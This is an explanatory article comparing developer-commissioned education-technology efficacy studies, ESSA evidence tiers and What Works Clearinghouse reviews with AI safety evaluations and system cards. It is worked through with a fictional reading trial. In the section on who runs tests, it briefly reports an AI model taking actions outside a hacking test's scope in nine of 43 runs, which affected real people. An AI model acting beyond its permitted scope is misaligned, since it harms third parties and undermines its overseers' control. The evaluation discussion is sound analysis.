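# Developer-funded studies in education technology and the credibility of AI safety evaluations

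## How an efficacy study and an AI safety evaluation work

An efficacy study compares people who use a product with similar people who do not, to estimate the product's effect. School districts in the United States consult these studies when choosing reading programs, mathematics software and, lately, AI tutors. An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something dangerous, whether it tends to do so, or whether the safeguards around it hold. Governments, business customers and the public depend on these evaluations when a company releases a new model, since few of them could run their own.

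Buyers or the public need the results of both kinds of test, but the developer, the company that makes the product, is best placed to produce them and profits when they are good. A software company already has schools using its program and holds the records of who logged in and for how long. An AI company has its model before anyone else does, along with versions that it never releases. Much of the evidence in both fields is therefore developer-commissioned, meaning that the developer carried out the study or paid someone else to do it. Education has had longer to deal with this conflict of interest. Researchers have estimated how much larger the benefits of education products look in developer-commissioned studies than in independent ones, and federal law sorts the evidence for a product into tiers.

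### One reading program, from start to finish

Suppose a company sells a reading program for fourth graders and recruits 100 students to find out whether it works. A computer randomly assigns 50 of them to use the program for a year and the other 50 to continue with ordinary lessons, which makes the study a randomized trial. If the students chose for themselves, those who used the program would differ from the rest in ways that nobody has fully recorded, such as having a keener teacher or more help at home. With random assignment, the groups differ at the start only by luck, so a gap between them at the end of the year can be explained only by the program or luck. Researchers who cannot randomize often match users with similar non-users instead. This design, called a quasi-experiment, accounts only for the differences they measured.

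At the end of the year everyone takes the same reading test. Some students have moved away by then or missed the test day, and 39 remain in the program group and 41 in the other. Their average scores are 59.12 and 54.34. (The scores come from a worked example in the handbook of the What Works Clearinghouse (2022), the US Department of Education's reviewer of education research. The program and the 20 missing students are fictional.)

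A gap of 4.78 points means little to anyone who does not know the test. Researchers therefore divide it by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. The result is the effect size:

d = (mean with product − mean without product) / standard deviation

The standard deviations of the two groups are 12.32 and 11.57, which pool to 11.94. So:

d = (59.12 − 54.34) / 11.94 = 4.78 / 11.94 = 0.40

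An effect of 0.40 would raise a student from the 50th percentile to the 66th. The Clearinghouse also multiplies the effect by a small-sample correction, here 0.99, and calls the result Hedges' g, which still rounds to 0.40.

The gap could still be due to chance. If the program had no effect, a gap at least this wide would appear in about 8 trials out of 100 (p = .077). By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when that figure is below 5 in 100, so the company cannot claim significance, even though a principal would welcome a 16-point rise in percentile rank. The standard error of the estimate is 0.22, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to above 0.8. Significance also depends on sample size, so a small trial can miss a real benefit, and a very large one can produce a significant result for a benefit too small to matter. The same gap among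 160 students would have been comfortably significant.

Attrition, the loss of participants between assignment and final measurement, can also distort the result. The program group lost 11 students and the other group lost 9. If they left for reasons unrelated to reading, the distortion is small. But suppose the 11 left because the program was too hard for them, and would have averaged 45 on the test. Including them would lower the program group's mean to about 56.0. If the 9 missing from the other group were typical of it, the gap would shrink to 1.7 points and the effect size to roughly 0.14. The averages of the students who stayed can't reveal this, so the Clearinghouse looks at both the total share of students lost and the difference in losses between the groups.

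Researchers also have to decide whether to count students who stay in the study but hardly use the program. An intent-to-treat analysis counts everyone assigned the product, whether or not they used it. Dropping the non-users usually makes the product look more effective than it is, because students who keep using a reading program tend to be the ones who would have done well anyway.

Even with honest data, the analyst's choices can change the result. In the Clearinghouse's example, adjusting for students' reading scores at the start of the year reduces the gap to 3.59 points and the effect size to 0.30. If researchers had randomly assigned eight whole classrooms instead of 80 individual students, the variance of the estimate would be about 2.8 times as large, and the standard error about two-thirds larger, because children in one classroom share a teacher and tend to score alike. An analyst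 who ignored the classrooms would report far more certainty than the trial could support.

### The same steps for an AI model

A safety evaluation also runs from a claim to a measurement to a published result. One example is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with two levels of safeguards.

An evaluation starts with a claim, often about a threshold that the developer wrote for itself. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers the automation of AI research. A model meets it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably involve such automation. Anthropic claims that Mythos 5.1 meets neither condition. Stating the claim matters because the same score can support one conclusion and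 be useless for another. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation department (ISED), advises evaluators to specify why they developed a test and which risks it addresses.

Nobody can test directly whether a model could replace a research staff, so the developer picks tasks as proxies. In one of Anthropic's internal tests, CoBench, staff give the model a snapshot of the company's code, logs and messages from a past date and ask it to find the root cause of a problem that Anthropic's engineers later solved. The link between this task and the ability to replace researchers is a matter of judgment. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its researchers would score at least 85%, and takes Mythos 5.1's lower score as evidence that it could not replace them.

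Testers then try to draw out the most that a model can do, a step called elicitation. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the testers gave it poor tools, too little time or the wrong instructions. In one protein-prediction test, Anthropic allowed each model a specialized processor and two million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), and sampled eight attempts per condition. On CoBench, Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, although Anthropic's staff found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful for this kind of work. The company says the score may be lower because Mythos 5.1 tends to run shorter investigations on the same budget.

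Refusals distort the results of a safety evaluation much as attrition distorts those of a school trial. A model trained to decline questions about dangerous viruses will score badly on a virology test whether or not it knows the answers. Anthropic therefore ran several of its biology tests on an earlier "helpful-only" version of its model, with the training against harmful requests removed. Even that version refused or underperformed on a small fraction of tasks, which Anthropic judged too minor to affect its conclusions.

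Evaluators need a threshold to interpret a score. Anthropic had set the threshold at 0.80 for two long virology tasks, and the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. For a set of virology questions with images, the threshold was the human experts' average of 0.221, and the model scored 0.58. Other scores are people's opinions. Anthropic asked specialists to rate from 0 to 4 how much the model had helped them plan a chemical or biological attack. Two chemists rated it as helpful as a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0.

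Developers have a good deal of discretion in going from scores to a verdict. Mythos 5.1 scored above the bar on the protein-prediction test, which Anthropic had chosen as an early indicator for its threshold on novel biological weapons. Anthropic still concluded that the model falls short of that threshold, because reviewers described weak original ideas and poor strategic judgment. That conclusion may well be right, and Anthropic had described the test as necessary but insufficient evidence. But readers cannot recompute the verdict from the scores the way they can recompute 4.78 / 11.94.

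The developer reports all this in a system card. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, describes system cards as technical reports on how AI systems are developed, evaluated and deployed. Developers publish them with the model and can revise them later. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on September 3, 2026, and amended it several times that month, once to correct health scores after finding a misconfigured test.

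### Tests without a comparison group

The largest difference in design is that a capability test often has no comparison group. To measure what a program adds, a school trial needs students who go without it. Testers measuring what a model can do have no untreated group to use, so they compare the model with a fixed threshold, human experts or its predecessors. When OpenAI tested Astra against malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads, for example, the model withstood 99.79% of the attacks, up from 96.23%. This is good evidence of improvement on those attacks, but much weaker evidence of how often an attacker with new methods would succeed.

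A comparison group matters again when an evaluation measures how much the model helps people. Anthropic and the Frontier Design Group ran an exercise in which five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in language models, planned a defense against an engineered crop disease. All five teams had access to the model. Seven of nine participants rated the task impossible without it, which is useful evidence, but having a group attempt the task without the model would have been more informative.

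The two designs also differ in how well they can rule out what they did not detect. A school trial that finds no effect comes with a standard error, so a reader can work out how large a benefit the trial might have missed. A capability test has no such built-in limit, and a model that solves most of the tasks may be able to do harder ones. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Claude Mythos 5, hoping to find an upper bound on its ability quickly, but could not establish one. METR judged on the wider evidence that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. Tests of behavior have a similar problem. OpenAI cautioned in the Astra card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

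### Who runs the test and who pays

In the simplest arrangement, the developer runs the test itself. A software company's research staff can run the reading trial, and Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house.

Or the developer pays an outsider that it has chosen. In education this is often a university team or a contract research firm. In AI, *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study that traces the tests cited in system cards to their funders, found that developers *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*

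 covers in some cases fund the outside organizations that help evaluate their models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI developers, describes companies engaging outside assessors at the times and depths they expect to be most useful. The same report lists sustainable funding for assessors among the matters still to settle.

Some outside evaluators accept access to a model but no money. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks under an unpaid agreement, with ten business days of access. It asked whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's AI research, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model.

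Finally, someone other than the developer may both pay for the study and choose who runs it. A government can commission a trial of a reading program whether or not the seller agrees. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran its own hacking test on Claude Mythos 5 and published its own report in August 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions outside the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, and that these affected real people and organizations. Charities can also pay. Founders Pledge, which directs donors' money, granted $200,000 to the research group Apart Research to test AI models for manipulation, for use by the European Union's AI Office.

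In these arrangements, different parties can control the funding, the choice of evaluator, the data and publication. An unpaid evaluator may therefore still depend on the developer for its facts. METR (2026) based its assessment of Mythos 5.1 mainly on background knowledge and on what Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It supplemented these with its own tests. For the next model, Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) referred readers to a later assessment that drew on much more internal information. A school trial with a government grant can have the same weakness if the only record of who used the software is on the seller's servers.

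Control over publication is another separate power. METR wrote the first draft of each of these three summaries for the later Claude models of 2026, Anthropic could review and edit the text, and METR signed off on the final version. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it, and that it made no redactions. Words like "independent" and "external" cover all of these cases, so it is better to ask about each power separately. The reporting template in *Audit Cards* (2025) has separate entries for who the auditor is, what resources it could access, the integrity of the process and how others reviewed the work.

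### What each developer hopes to find

A seller of learning software wants an efficacy study to find a large effect, whereas an AI developer usually wants a safety test to find no problems. Under the frameworks that the Frontier Model Forum describes, a model that crosses a capability threshold requires safeguards and further evaluation of the risk, which cost money and may delay its release.

Alarming results can also be good publicity for a developer. Leicht's *The AI Eval Political Economy* argues that evidence that a model is dangerously good at hacking or biology is also evidence that it is capable, and that developers have used somewhat frightening findings to their advantage. The system card for Mythos 5.1 includes both tests of dangerous capabilities and benchmarks where a high score helps sell the product. In the chapters on weapons and automated research, Anthropic argues that the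 model falls short of certain thresholds, and in a later chapter it reports record scores on several outside benchmarks.

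## The four evidence tiers in US education law

When American schools spend federal money on learning programs, the programs must sometimes have evidence behind them. This requirement dates from the Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015 (ESSA), which replaced No Child Left Behind as the main federal law on schools. The earlier law used the phrase "scientifically based research" more than 100 times, according to *NCLB Rewrite Sets New Path on School Research* (Sparks, 2016). ESSA calls for programs to be "evidence-based" and recognizes four tiers of evidence.

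The U.S. Code's *Definitions* for federal school programs sets out the four tiers. To reach any of the top three, a program needs a statistically significant effect on student outcomes, or on other relevant outcomes, in at least one "well-designed and well-implemented" study. Which of the three it reaches depends on the study's design.

| Tier | Evidence required | School improvement funds |
|---|---|---|
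| 1. Strong | A significant effect in at least one experimental study, such as a randomized trial | Eligible |
| 2. Moderate | A significant effect in at least one quasi-experiment | Eligible |
| 3. Promising | A significant effect in at least one correlational study with statistical controls for selection bias | Eligible |
| 4. Demonstrates a rationale | Research findings or a positive evaluation suggesting that the program is likely to work, plus ongoing efforts to examine its effects | Not eligible |

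A correlational study tests whether students who use a product more also do better. Its statistical controls, like matching in a quasi-experiment, account only for differences the researchers measured.

The tiers matter most for school improvement funds, which come from Title I, the main federal program for schools with many low-income students. The U.S. Code's *School improvement* provisions require each state to reserve at least 7% of its Title I grant and use at least 95% of that reserve to support struggling schools. A separate provision on school improvement grants requires at least moderate evidence for whole-school reform programs offered by an outside developer.

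The conditions on other money are looser. According to the California Department of Education's *Evidence-Based Interventions Under the ESSA*, all other programs under the law's first four titles can rely on any of the four tiers. The *ESSA evidence provisions explainer* (2016) adds that for many optional uses, such as teacher training paid for by a district, the requirement applies only if the state decides that evidence is "reasonably available". If the state makes no such finding, districts can spend the money on programs with no evidence.

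### From the statute to a working rule

Congress did not define "well-designed", but the Department of Education defined it for its competitive grants in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions that apply to all Department programs*. Under these rules, a single study counts as strong evidence if it is an experiment that fully meets What Works Clearinghouse standards, covers at least 350 people at more than one site, and has students and settings that overlap with those the applicant proposes to serve. For everyone else, the department's *Using Evidence to Strengthen Education Investments* (2023) describes this framework as a helpful but optional guide.

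A district can look up a program's rating on Evidence for ESSA, a website run by a research center at Johns Hopkins University that aims to rate every program in general use. The site's *Standards and Procedures* (2026), the third version of its rules, sets numerical thresholds where the law uses only general terms. A program earns a Strong rating with a randomized trial of at least 350 students in at least two schools, and a Moderate rating with a quasi-experiment of the same size. Several smaller studies can be pooled to reach 350. The program must usually run for at least ten weeks, and the analysis must account for how students are grouped into classes and schools.

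For the top two tiers, the two groups' attrition rates may differ by no more than 15 percentage points. The limit does not cover total attrition, so a trial that lost 40% of both groups would still meet it.

A study can earn at most a Promising rating if it has too few students or if its results are significant only when the analyst ignores how students are grouped into classrooms and schools. The same cap applies to quasi-experiments that include only students with complete test data, because nobody can tell how many students dropped out. American Institutes for Research's *Every Student Succeeds Act Evidence Criteria* (2019) similarly moves a randomized trial with high attrition down to Tier 2, and a quasi-experiment whose groups did not match at the start down to Tier 3.

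The trial of the fictional reading program from the previous section lost 22% of one group and 18% of the other, well within the attrition limit. But its result was not significant (p = .077), so the site would list the program under "Qualifying Studies Found No Significant Positive Outcomes". With 160 students and the same gap in scores, the result would have been significant and the program could have been rated Promising. A Strong rating would require at least 190 more students and, if the trial had only one school, a second school.

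### One significant study can be enough

A program's rating depends mainly on its most successful study. Under version 3, a significant negative result can override a positive one, but a null result (one that is not significant in either direction) does not count as negative. A program with one significant positive trial and nine null ones can therefore be rated Strong.

Suppose a product has no effect at all. About 5% of its trials will still give a significant result by luck, half of them in the product's favor. That is a 2.5% chance per trial. Over n independent trials, the chance of at least one significant positive result is:

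1 − 0.975ⁿ

The chance that a useless product has at least one success is 22% with 10 trials, 40% with 20, and more than 50% with 28.

The rule on negative results makes it harder for a useless product to earn the rating, because such a product is as likely to produce a significant negative result as a significant positive one. If a single significant negative result always cancelled the rating, a useless product's chance of earning it over n trials would be 0.975ⁿ − 0.95ⁿ, or 18% for 10 trials and 24% for 20. But reviewers can apply the rule only to trials they can see, so a developer that withholds its negative results raises those chances back to 22% and 40%.

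Withholding null results also does harm, even though they would not have changed the rating. Evidence for ESSA publishes an average effect size across all of a program's eligible studies, whether or not they were significant. If all ten trials of a useless product were public, that average would probably be close to zero and a careful buyer would notice. The buyer sees a substantial benefit if the only public trial is the one that was significant by chance, because in a trial of 350 students, randomized individually and with no adjustment for earlier scores, an effect has to be about 0.21 or more to be significant. The site's reviewers search databases, journals and publishers' websites and accept unpublished studies, but they cannot find a trial that a company never disclosed.

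A single trial can give a developer several chances to earn a rating. Evidence for ESSA's *Standards and Procedures* (2024), the previous version, required results reported by grade to be significant across a band of grades, such as third to sixth. Version 3 accepts a single grade if the analysis for that grade meets the tier's other requirements, including sample size. If a trial reports three grades separately, a useless product has about a 7% chance of success in at least one. A program can also earn a rating from its results in one state of a multi-state study. In the rules' example, a reading program that succeeds in Kansas but shows no significant effect in Iowa still qualifies as Moderate on the Kansas results. Results for the subgroup of students most at risk can also qualify a program.

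How much this matters depends on how many trials were run for each rating. Suppose there are 100 products, of which 20 work, and trials detect a real effect 80% of the time. If each product gets one trial, 16 of the working products and 2 of the useless ones will succeed, so about one successful product in nine is useless. If each gets ten trials and only the best one counts, all 20 working products will almost certainly succeed, but so will about 18 useless ones. A buyer can't tell from the rating how many trials were run.

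Cost makes ten randomized trials unlikely for most companies. Boston University's *EVAL EdTech Evaluation Challenge* offered its winner an independent trial valued at $150,000. Matched comparisons using existing student records are easier to repeat, and an analyst can look at the results from several districts before deciding which to write up. Under the 2024 rules, a study could reach only Promising if researchers chose the sample after the outcomes were known. Version 3 allows such a study to reach Moderate if it starts from every student with baseline data, because how researchers choose the sample is considered more important than when. This requirement addresses the loss of students from a study's data, but an analyst can still leave whole studies unreported. The risk of a lucky result is therefore probably higher in the Moderate and Promising tiers than in Strong.

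Federal guidance tells schools to look beyond one study. *Using Evidence to Strengthen Education Investment*, the 2016 version, noted that the law requires only "at least one study" but advised users to consider all the relevant evidence. The Department's 2023 revision suggests asking what most studies of a program find, including any null or negative results. This is good advice, but schools can apply it only to published results.

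### Who paid for the study

Under both the statute and the 2023 guidance, a program's tier does not depend on who ran or paid for the study. A company can run its own randomized trial, and if the design is good enough, the result counts as strong evidence, just as an independent trial's would.

Elsewhere in the same list of definitions in the U.S. Code, Congress required "a rigorous, third-party evaluation" for "pay for success" projects, in which the government pays only if agreed outcomes are achieved. The federal regulations also define an "independent evaluation" as one designed and carried out independently of the organizations that develop or implement a program. But the definitions of the tiers do not use that term, and the regulatory definition does not address who pays for the evaluation.

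Evidence for ESSA's rules do not cover funding either, and a developer may run the trial that earns its own product a Strong rating. The rules require an independent evaluator in only two cases. The first is a study that relies only on public averages for schools, districts or states. Since the outcomes are often visible before the analysis begins, an analyst could keep trying comparison groups until one gave a significant result. The evaluator must therefore set the rules for forming the groups in advance, and the study can be rated no higher than Promising. The second case is findings about user satisfaction, which must come from a third party, such as a school district, not the product's owner. Those findings appear on the site but do not affect the rating.

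The site is stricter about its own conflicts of interest. If a study has an author employed by Johns Hopkins, or the university is affiliated with the program, a trained external reviewer grades the study. The same concern seems to apply when a developer produces the study. The site's design rules restrict what a developer can do within a study, but not which studies it chooses to submit. For example, random assignment stops a company from picking the keenest students, and the attrition limit makes it harder to lose the weakest ones.

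States can add their own requirements. The Texas Education Agency's *2026–27 HB 1416 Ratio Waiver List Application Resources*, which cover the state's list of approved software for catch-up instruction, require studies that a scholarly journal has peer-reviewed. They also state that the company must not have paid for "the external review or evaluation". This wording appears in the definition of peer review, so it is unclear whether a company may still pay for the study itself. Texas also has a third-party reviewer grade the research, but each application may include no more than two studies, which the company chooses.

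### The lowest tier and the market in badges

The lowest tier requires no evidence that a product works. According to the U.S. Department of Education's *Using Evidence to Demonstrate a Rationale for Educational Technology Use*, a product at this level has a logic model, a diagram or description of how its activities should lead to better outcomes. It also has support from earlier research, and an education agency or outside evaluator is working to find out whether it is effective.

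The Department's example is a district interested in an app meant to help children see themselves as capable of science. The district finds no rigorous evidence on the app, so it draws up a logic model and tries it with 100 students in four classrooms for eight weeks, with surveys before and after. The scores improve, but without a comparison group the district can't know whether the app was responsible. The Department presents the trial as a first step towards a better study. Evidence for ESSA does not rate products at this level.

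Digital Promise, a nonprofit that works on education technology, offers companies a certification called *Research-Based Design*, labeled "ESSA Tier 4". An applicant must submit a logic model with at least five research citations, an annotated bibliography supporting five design decisions, and one qualitative study of users' experiences. It must also make the research basis easy to find and sign a letter on data privacy. The certification lasts two years. The statute's definition of Tier 4 includes an ongoing study of the product's effects, but the certification does not require one.

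Applicants pay for the review. EdWeek Market Brief's *Got a Research Base?* put the fee at $399 when the certification launched. Digital Promise had invited 100 companies, of which 30 responded and 13 earned the badge, so paying did not guarantee earning it. Karen Cator, then its chief executive, said the badge did not reflect any research on whether the product worked.

Digital Promise also offers a Tier 3 certification, *Evidence-Based Edtech*, which does require a study of the product's impact. Correlational studies qualify, and the published requirements have no rule about who ran or paid for the study.

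Digital Promise tells applicants, in an undated set of answers, that it keeps both refusals and the list of applicants confidential. On its *How It Works* page, it invites companies that are turned down to reapply. Confidentiality probably encourages companies to apply and improve their products' research base, but it also means a school can't tell whether a product without a badge failed the review or was never submitted.

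Sellers use the labels in their marketing. A January 2026 press release, PR Newswire's *VariQuest Visual and Kinesthetic Learning Suite Awarded Research-Based Design*, described a company's Tier 4 certification as a "rigorous, reliable signal" for buyers. PR Newswire's *Product Certification Provides Transparency to Edtech Marketplace* (2024) used the same phrase for a Tier 3 certification, although only the Tier 3 product needed a study of its impact. Leanlab Education's *ESSA Tier III Promising Evidence Badge* provides ready-made posts and newsletter text with blanks for company names. Instructure, an education software company that runs a badge program, tells sellers in *ESSA Evidence Badges* that "More badges = larger research base".

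The press releases accurately describe what the certifications cover. But "ESSA Tier 4" sounds like a federal grade, and a busy principal could easily think it means that the product raises scores. Digital Promise encourages schools to rely on the labels when they buy. Its *How Do Education Leaders Know if an Edtech Tool is Likely to Work?* (2024) says schools can ensure compliance with the ESSA tiers by requiring vendors to apply for Digital Promise's certifications. But the Tier 4 certification would not be enough for school improvement funds.

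### The case for having tiers

The main argument for tiers is that schools have to act before the research is finished. A district with struggling readers this year can't wait for a randomized trial of every program it might use, and for many groups of students no such trial exists. The Department acknowledges that evidence from a setting exactly like a school's own can be hard to find, and suggests that where evidence is limited, schools can try something new if they have a logic model and a plan to study the results. A rule that accepted only randomized trials would leave many schools with nothing suitable to buy, or push states to waive the rule.

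The tiers also let schools without statistical expertise consider study design when choosing a program. Other things being equal, a program with a good randomized trial is a safer choice than one with a correlational study. A developer whose product is rated Promising has a reason to pay for a better study, because a Strong rating will help it compete.

The law rewards better study designs less than the four tiers might suggest. A correlational study makes a program eligible for school improvement funds just as a randomized trial does, at a fraction of the cost. The difference in design matters mainly for competitive grants and whole-school reform. The federal program for home visits to families with young children is stricter about weaker evidence. According to America Forward's *Setting the Right Standard* (2026), states must spend at least three-quarters of the program's money on approaches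 backed by rigorous experiments or quasi-experiments. They can spend the rest on less proven approaches, but must evaluate them.

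## How the What Works Clearinghouse reviews a study

The Department of Education founded the What Works Clearinghouse in 2002 to help schools find the "scientifically based research" that No Child Left Behind called for. The department's research arm, the Institute of Education Sciences, oversees it and hires contractors to do much of the work. The clearinghouse publishes reviews of single studies, intervention reports that pool the studies of one program, and practice guides that recommend teaching methods.

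Suppose the company behind the fictional reading program paid a research firm to run its trial of 100 fourth graders and now wants a good federal rating. The What Works Clearinghouse's 2022 handbook (version 5.0) describes how the trial would be reviewed.

### From manuscript to rating

Before reviewers will accept a study, the company must make the complete manuscript available online, either free or by subscription. The study must also be in English, no more than 20 years old, and mostly about learners or educators in the United States or a few other English-speaking countries. There is no minimum sample size or duration.

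Like Evidence for ESSA, the clearinghouse cannot rate a trial that the company never discloses. If the research firm gave four tests and reported two, reviewers will rate only those two. Results that the authors reveal only in answer to a reviewer's question do not count until they are published. Preregistration, in which researchers file their plan before they have results, would make such omissions easier to spot. The Institute of Education Sciences encourages preregistration in a separate set of principles, but it does not affect the clearinghouse's ratings.

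Next, reviewers look at the test. It must appear to measure what it is meant to measure, give reasonably consistent scores, and be given the same way to both groups. It also can't be "overaligned" with the program. A comprehension test built on passages that only the program group had read would fail, because those students would have an unfair advantage. We will assume for now that the firm used the state's reading test, which raises none of these problems.

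Reviewers then check for confounds, which are factors other than the program that are always present in one group and never in the other. The most common is a single teacher or school. If one teacher taught all the program students and none of the others, reviewers could not separate the program's effect from the teacher's, and the study would fail immediately.

The trial used random assignment, so it can still earn the top rating if the researchers kept the groups as they were assigned. If the firm excluded students who rarely logged in, as software companies might be tempted to do, reviewers would treat the trial as "compromised" and judge it by the rules for quasi-experiments. The handbook's general preference is for an intent-to-treat analysis.

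The clearinghouse uses a statistical model to estimate how much bias a given pattern of attrition could cause, and counts attrition as low if the estimate is under 0.05 standard deviations. The trial lost 20% of its students overall. At that level, the two groups' loss rates may differ by up to 10.0 percentage points under the model's optimistic assumptions, or 5.4 under its cautious ones. They differed by 4 points, so the trial's attrition counts as low under either set. The review team chooses which assumptions to use and must record its reasons. A reading program used in ordinary lessons would usually get the optimistic limit, since it is unlikely to affect who stays in school, while a dropout prevention program would usually get the cautious one.

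These limits tighten as total losses grow. A trial that lost 50% of one group and 35% of the other would satisfy Evidence for ESSA's 15-point rule, but the clearinghouse would class its attrition as high.

A randomized trial with low attrition does not have to show that its groups started out alike. Quasi-experiments do, and so do compromised trials. Reviewers compare the groups' averages on a pretest or similar measure. Suppose the standard deviation of the pretest is 12 points:

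- A gap of up to 0.6 points (0.05 standard deviations) passes.
- A gap between 0.6 and 3 points passes only if the analysis adjusts for it statistically.
- A gap above 3 points (0.25 standard deviations) fails, whatever the analyst does.

The study then gets one of three research ratings. (WWC is the clearinghouse's abbreviation for itself.)

| Research rating | What usually earns it |
|---|---|
| Meets WWC Standards Without Reservations | A randomized trial with its random assignment intact and low attrition |
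| Meets WWC Standards With Reservations | A quasi-experiment that satisfies the baseline rule, or a randomized trial that has high attrition or is compromised but meets the baseline requirements that then apply |
| Does Not Meet WWC Standards | A study with no acceptable test, with a confound, or with groups that fail a baseline requirement |

The fictional trial earns the top rating for the quality of its design. Reviewers then give the program a second rating, for effectiveness, in each outcome domain, such as reading comprehension or vocabulary. A significant positive result counts as strong, moderate or promising evidence, matching the top three ESSA tiers. A significant negative result is rated "negative effects", and any other result is rated "uncertain effects".

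The Clearinghouse gives the reading program a rating of "uncertain effects" because its result has p = .077. The company could still truthfully advertise that its study met federal standards without reservations, and a hurried buyer might not realize that the study did not establish a benefit.

The 2022 handbook also made it harder for a study to earn a good rating from one lucky result. Previously, a study received the highest effectiveness rating that any of its main findings earned. Now reviewers average all the main findings within a domain and rate the average. But the clearinghouse still lists a study by its best result across domains. A program with no effect, tested in four unrelated domains, therefore has about a 10% chance of at least one success. The chance would be somewhat lower for a reading program, because reading skills are related to each other.

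### The payer and the test

No step in reviewing a randomized trial or quasi-experiment involves finding out who paid for it. The company's trial would get the same ratings if a university had run it with a government grant. The handbook mentions funders mainly in its guidance on which studies to review first. Studies funded by the Institute of Education Sciences are among the priorities.

The handbook recognizes that developers and study authors may have conflicts of interest, and it addresses them through its rules on tests. Since 2022, in What Works Clearinghouse reviews of individual studies, results from nonindependent tests in certain domains can no longer determine the effectiveness rating. The Clearinghouse introduced this rule out of concern that tests written by developers or study authors can produce different effect sizes from independent tests. The effect sizes from nonindependent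 tests tend to be larger.

A test is nonindependent if the program's developer wrote it, or if the study's authors wrote it and it is not in wider use. The What Works Clearinghouse's *Study Review Protocol* (2025) defines wider use as use in at least two studies by research teams that share no members and do not include the program's developer. A test that one company wrote counts as independent when researchers use it to evaluate another company's program.

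Suppose the research firm had used the company's own comprehension test, and the program group had scored significantly higher. If the test was not overaligned, the result could still meet the clearinghouse's standards, but only as a "supplemental" finding. If the study had no other findings, its research rating would drop to "with reservations" and its effectiveness rating would be "uncertain effects", however large the gain.

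The protocol applies the rule to all mathematics domains, broad achievement tests and most literacy domains. Writing quality, science and social skills are among the exceptions, so a company selling science software could earn a rating with a test it wrote itself. Intervention reports can also include nonindependent tests if the protocol for that topic explains why they are needed.

The rule is an improvement, but it applies regardless of who funded the study. A company-funded trial that uses a state test counts in full, while a professor with no commercial ties who writes a new algebra test for a trial cannot earn a rating from that test until other teams use it. A good test also doesn't stop a developer from influencing the evidence in other ways, such as choosing favorable schools or shelving a disappointing trial. This matters because researchers have found a developer effect among studies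 that had already passed the clearinghouse's review.

### The people who do the reviews

Reviewers typically have a graduate degree in education or the social sciences. They must complete the clearinghouse's training and pass a multiple-choice exam, with up to four attempts at each section. The training is free and open to anyone.

Under the standard procedure, one certified reviewer rates the study. If the study fails, a senior colleague called a reconciler confirms the decision. If it passes, a second certified reviewer rates it separately, and the reconciler settles any disagreements. Favorable ratings therefore get more scrutiny than unfavorable ones, which is sensible when authors and developers mostly want their studies to pass.

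When a manuscript omits something important, such as a standard deviation or the number of students originally assigned, the reviewers write to the authors and usually give them two weeks to reply. They do not request new analyses, so the review mostly checks what the authors report. If the research firm had misreported how many students dropped out, the reviewers would be unlikely to notice.

Outside experts also review each intervention report and practice guide before publication.

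In November 2025 the clearinghouse began a pilot that uses two people to review a study instead of the usual three. A lead reviewer and a deputy each read the study and take notes, then meet to settle their differences. The deputy completes the formal review, and the lead checks and finalizes it. The pilot is meant to test whether this is faster without reducing quality. A possible drawback is that the second person no longer completes a rating before hearing the first person's views.

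The same protocol allows AI tools to help search for studies, screen them, extract data, summarize programs, draft questions to authors and apply the evidence standards. Humans must oversee every phase. Certified reviewers must still conduct the reviews, and another certified reviewer must check every review of a study that meets standards.

### Project CRISS and the weight of small studies

Critics have argued that the clearinghouse accepts too much weak evidence and that it excludes too much good evidence. A commentary in Education Week (2007) made the first criticism, arguing that the clearinghouse rightly stressed random assignment but ignored other sources of bias, and so gave its highest ratings to programs whose studies were often very small and very brief.

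The best-documented example is Project CRISS, a training program for teachers that aims to improve reading in grades 3 to 12. Straight Talk on Evidence, a website that scrutinizes claims about social programs, examined the clearinghouse's report on it. Two studies had met the standards:

| | First study (1994) | Second study (2010) |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 231 students in 12 classrooms | 2,338 students in 38 schools |
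| Length | 18 weeks | A full school year |
| Test | Written by the research team | Independent, standardized |
| Effect on comprehension | 1.1 standard deviations | Not significant, with the comparison group slightly ahead |

An effect of 1.1 would move an average student to the 86th percentile, which is extraordinary for a reading program. The second study, which the Institute of Education Sciences sponsored, was far more informative. The developer trained and supported the teachers in it, so poor training does not obviously explain the result. A further year of data also showed no significant effect, although the clearinghouse's report covered only the first year.

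The clearinghouse averaged the two results as if they deserved equal weight. It concluded that CRISS had "potentially positive effects" and would move an average student to the 70th percentile. The program's website then cited the report as evidence that CRISS was "research-validated".

The arithmetic shows how much the weighting matters. If the second effect is treated as zero, a simple average is (1.1 + 0) / 2 = 0.55, close to the clearinghouse's figure. Weighting by the number of students gives:

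(231 × 1.1 + 2,338 × 0) / (231 + 2,338) = 0.10

An effect size of 0.10 would move an average student only to the 54th percentile. This figure is only a rough guide because proper weights depend on standard errors, which also reflect how students are grouped into classrooms and schools.

According to Straight Talk on Evidence, officials at the Institute of Education Sciences discussed a draft of this critique by phone and were open to it, but they couldn't publish a reply because of a policy against written comments for outside websites. The current rules would almost certainly produce a different rating. The 2022 handbook weights studies by their precision, excludes studies more than 20 years old, and would normally keep the first study's homemade test from setting a rating.

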